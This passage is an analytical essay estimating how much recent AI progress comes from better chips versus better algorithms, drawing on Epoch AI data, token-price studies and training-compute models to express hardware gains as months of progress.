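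OpenAI's growth looks similar when measured by power. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing power, including the effect of better hardware, grew about fourfold a year. Computing power per watt therefore rose by about a third a year, which accounts for about a fifth of the growth in computing power.

The industry as a whole has added capacity at the same pace as the supercomputers. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The data show signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because the data end in July 2026, before NVIDIA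 had recorded any Rubin sales.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the Google TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. Most of the increase therefore came from shipping more chips, since the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

These figures count only arithmetic, which misses much of what newer chips add for running AI agents. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure of capacity also includes memory and the links between chips. Each unit of arithmetic could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, mostly because of newer chips.

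Memory capacity is one likely reason. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes a "memory capacity wall", which occurs when agents' conversations are so long that a chip has room for only a few. The chip's arithmetic units and memory bandwidth can then both be underused at once. In that case, a chip with more memory would do more work even with the same peak speed and bandwidth.

### Why the same result gets cheaper

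Researchers can also use the price of running a model to separate the sources of progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly the price of achieving a given test score falls, and how much of the fall comes from better algorithms.

The study used the cheapest provider's token prices for each model, taken from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's website covering April 2024 to November 2025. The models' scores and token counts came from Epoch AI's records. Multiplying tokens by prices gave the cost of a whole test. The total matters because newer models often cost less per token but write many more tokens before answering.

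The tests were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems called OTIS Mock AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). For each one they fitted an equation:

> log(price of running the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time in years

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The number c gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. If c is −1.67, for example, the price falls each year by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

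In these results, the price fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold for AIME. Gundlach and colleagues then removed two other causes:

1. **Competition.** They repeated the calculation with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rival providers sell access to the same model, so none of them should be able to charge much more than the computing costs.
2. **Hardware.** They divided the result by 1.43, their estimate of the yearly fall in the price of computing power.

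The remaining progress, a little over threefold a year on both tests, is algorithmic. The competition row below is the rate for all models divided by the rate for open-weight models.

| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Hardware's share, in doublings | 21% | 15% |

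The threefold figure is less precise than the near-agreement between the two tests suggests. The 90% confidence intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA-Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, the price fell 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points, the interval is wide enough to include the possibility of no fall.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. With every open-weight model counted, the price of achieving a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. That is less than the hardware adjustment alone, which would suggest that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many developers had aims other than scoring well cheaply on this test, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold figure describes the models that offer the best value, not typical ones.

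The hardware adjustment is probably the weakest step. Its source is an Epoch AI article by Rahman, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, whose title implies a factor of 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues read it as a 30% fall in cost, which gives 1.43. The difference is small, but neither number reflects how much better the new machines are at inference, which is a larger problem.

The H100 and the GB200 came into wide use about two years apart, so the GB200's sevenfold cost advantage with DeepSeek R1 is a gain of about 2.6-fold a year. Combining the 1.43 with the extra 1.8-fold gain in Li's figures gives almost the same number, 2.5. If inference hardware improved that fast, it would account for more than half of the fall in GPQA-Diamond prices, and algorithms would account for a factor of only 1.8. This probably overstates hardware's share, because DeepSeek R1 suits large racks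 unusually well and Li's figures cover a later year. Still, a good part of the gain that the study attributes to algorithms may come from better chips.

Later data show costs falling even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold per year across five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less.

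Hardware can account for only a small part of that drop. If peak performance per dollar grew 49% a year, it would rise 1.8-fold in 18 months. Even with a tenfold hardware gain, like the one from the H100 to the later Blackwell racks at ordinary speeds, smaller models, better software and lower margins would have to account for the remaining factor of more than 70.

Margins probably matter most when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on the article, suggested that investors might be subsidising the prices. Either a premium or a subsidy would affect prices regardless of how good the chips are.

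Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending per question. From a starting score of 50%, their fitted trend reaches 79% after a year, or 66% if the price stays the same. Higher spending explained much less of the progress on the other two tests.

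### Algorithms and training

Ho and colleagues study training instead of prices. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. A model's predicted score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so the method can compare an old model with a new one even if those two have no benchmark in common.

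They then relate capability to training:

> capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Computing power and algorithms usually improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in their capability should come from computing alone.

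The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e to the power 1.77 is about 6, so each year a developer could reach the same capability with about a sixth of the computing needed the year before. The estimates for the three families varied widely, though, with yearly reductions of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold.

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Algorithms contributed 0.30 units, which leaves 0.25 for more computing. If hardware performance per dollar grew 49% a year, hardware contributed 0.168 × ln 1.49, or 0.07 units, and larger budgets contributed most of the remaining 0.18. Hardware's share is again about an eighth of the total, though this calculation bases the growth in computing on the models themselves instead of on OpenAI's spending.

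The sixfold and threefold estimates measure different savings, so they don't contradict each other. Ho and colleagues count the operations needed to train a model of a given capability, while Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of using one. A method that makes models do more computation before answering can raise a test score with little extra training. Ho and colleagues would count this as algorithmic progress because they leave out the cost of using a model, even though running the method means paying for more chips.

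Other definitions of algorithmic progress give much higher rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached a given capability level with less training computation than any before them. By that measure, the computation needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Catching up with a known capability is probably easier than reaching it first, so this rate is less informative about the leading models.

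Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Anthropic has better data on its own models than any outsider, and public estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

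If outsiders overestimate how much computing went into the newest models in particular, they also underestimate algorithmic progress. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a threefold overestimate would lower the estimate of algorithmic progress by 0.18 units, more than half a year's worth.

### What a hardware gain is worth in months

Falling prices give a simple way to judge the size of a hardware gain. Suppose the price of a given result falls g-fold a year. After t months it has fallen by a factor of g to the power t ÷ 12. A one-off hardware gain of m-fold per dollar lowers the price as much as waiting for:

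> months = 12 × ln m ÷ ln g

The table applies this to a simple doubling and to three gains from earlier comparisons of NVIDIA's racks.

| Hardware gain per dollar | g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Vera Rubin over an up-to-date GB200 at ordinary speeds) | 3.0 months | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 7 (GB200 over H100, DeepSeek R1 at 54 tokens per second) | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
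| 10 (NVIDIA's promise for Vera Rubin over the GB200) | 17.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 |

If Rubin cuts a buyer's costs by a factor of 1.5 instead of the expected ten, the buyer will be two to three months ahead instead of about a year.

By the same formula, Nebius's 20% rent increase would cancel only about six weeks of progress at g = 5. This explains how tokens could get cheaper in 2026 even as chip rents rose. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That pushes up rents, but better models and software can still reduce the computation needed for each answer.

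Because g already includes the usual hardware improvements, the months are not additional to the trend. The contribution of those improvements is clearer when they are removed. At the GPQA-Diamond rate of 5.3-fold a year, a tenfold fall in price takes 16.5 months, but it would take 21 months without the 1.43-fold yearly gain from hardware.

Making answers cheaper is also different from making a model more capable. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, doubling the operations in a training run adds 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units, which is about 2.5 months of progress at the frontier. Rubin's best early result in training was about 1.3 times as much work per dollar, which would add roughly one month of progress.

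### How hardware and algorithms affect each other

All these calculations treat the factors as independent, but cheaper computing also lets companies run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Judging by Anthropic's spending, these experiments seem to matter more than the final training runs. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million GPU-hours at the speed Meta reached with its H100s on Llama 3, and would cost roughly $80 million at SemiAnalysis's estimate of an owner's costs. That is less than 1% of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

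Most of a new chip's effect on a company like this must therefore come through research and serving customers. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains but, in the same post, calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if better algorithms come largely from running many experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in computing also contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in computing slows algorithmic progress too. The model also rules out runaway progress from software alone, a strong assumption that some researchers would dispute.

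The spillover could raise hardware's share noticeably. In the OpenAI example, hardware directly supplied 12% of the overall growth and about 27% of the growth in raw computing power. Nobody knows how much algorithmic progress depends on growth in computing, but if half of it does, hardware also accounts for 27% of that half. That adds 7 points to hardware's share, for a total of 19%.

Some algorithms also work better the more computing there is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the transformer as an example: its advantage over the LSTM, an older design for language models, grows with scale. This makes it impossible to divide the credit in only one way. Suppose a new algorithm doubles efficiency on a small machine but raises it tenfold on a machine with ten times the power:

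| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 1 | 2 |
| New machine | 10 | 100 |

Together, the two changes bring a 100-fold gain, but hardware's share depends on which came first. If the algorithm came first, it gets credit for a factor of 2 and the machine for a factor of 50, so hardware's share is 85%. If the machine came first, each gets credit for a factor of 10, and hardware's share is 50%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that algorithmic gains may depend on scale, but they didn't have enough data to test this and assumed that the gains don't.

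Other methods need particular hardware, such as circuits for 4-bit arithmetic or fast links for spreading a model's experts over many GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs as algorithmic progress, and many of the best-value models at higher scores in their data used these designs. Part of the savings from these designs may depend on the hardware that runs them.

### Why nobody has isolated one release

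A single chip generation affects model capability little compared with the other differences between models. By the estimate above, doubling hardware performance adds about 0.12 units if a laboratory puts all of the gain into a larger training run. The ten best models in the data from Ho and colleagues, which came from several companies, differed by about 0.2 units.

A new chip also has no clear starting date. Large training runs on it may come long after the announcement, as with the GB200 NVL72, and by then the developers have also changed the model, the data and the budget. Most laboratories use several generations of chips at once and rarely say which ones trained a given model.

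Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They connect this with reasoning models, but the change came several months before the first of those. It also came just after the year in which sales of computing power grew sixfold, mostly because of the H100. The dates fit either reasoning models or the growth in hardware as the cause, or both. The acceleration may also not have been real, since their method detected one 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

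Progress in individual models is also hard to explain. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers why Anthropic's Mythos model was so far ahead of the trend. Anthropic may simply have caught up after lagging behind, or it may have used an unusually large training run, given that the model costs about five times as much to use. The model may also have learned more general skills, or AI tools may have made the company's researchers faster. Better chips could have contributed to the large training run and the faster research, but no public information shows how much.

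Export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on how much hardware matters, because they kept the best chips from some developers. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, a sevenfold difference in training operations corresponds to a gap of about seven months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. The two figures probably agree by luck, because national totals are a poor guide to what one company used, and Chinese developers can also learn from the published methods and the outputs of American models.

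A laboratory could properly test hardware's contribution to AI progress on a small scale by giving several pairs of research teams the same budget and six months to build models. One team in each pair would use older chips and the other would use new ones, and the laboratory would then compare the best models they produced. The teams would need the freedom to redesign their models, since a model designed for the older chips might not use the new chips' features. They would also need enough time for the software on the new chips to mature. No laboratory appears to have published such a trial.
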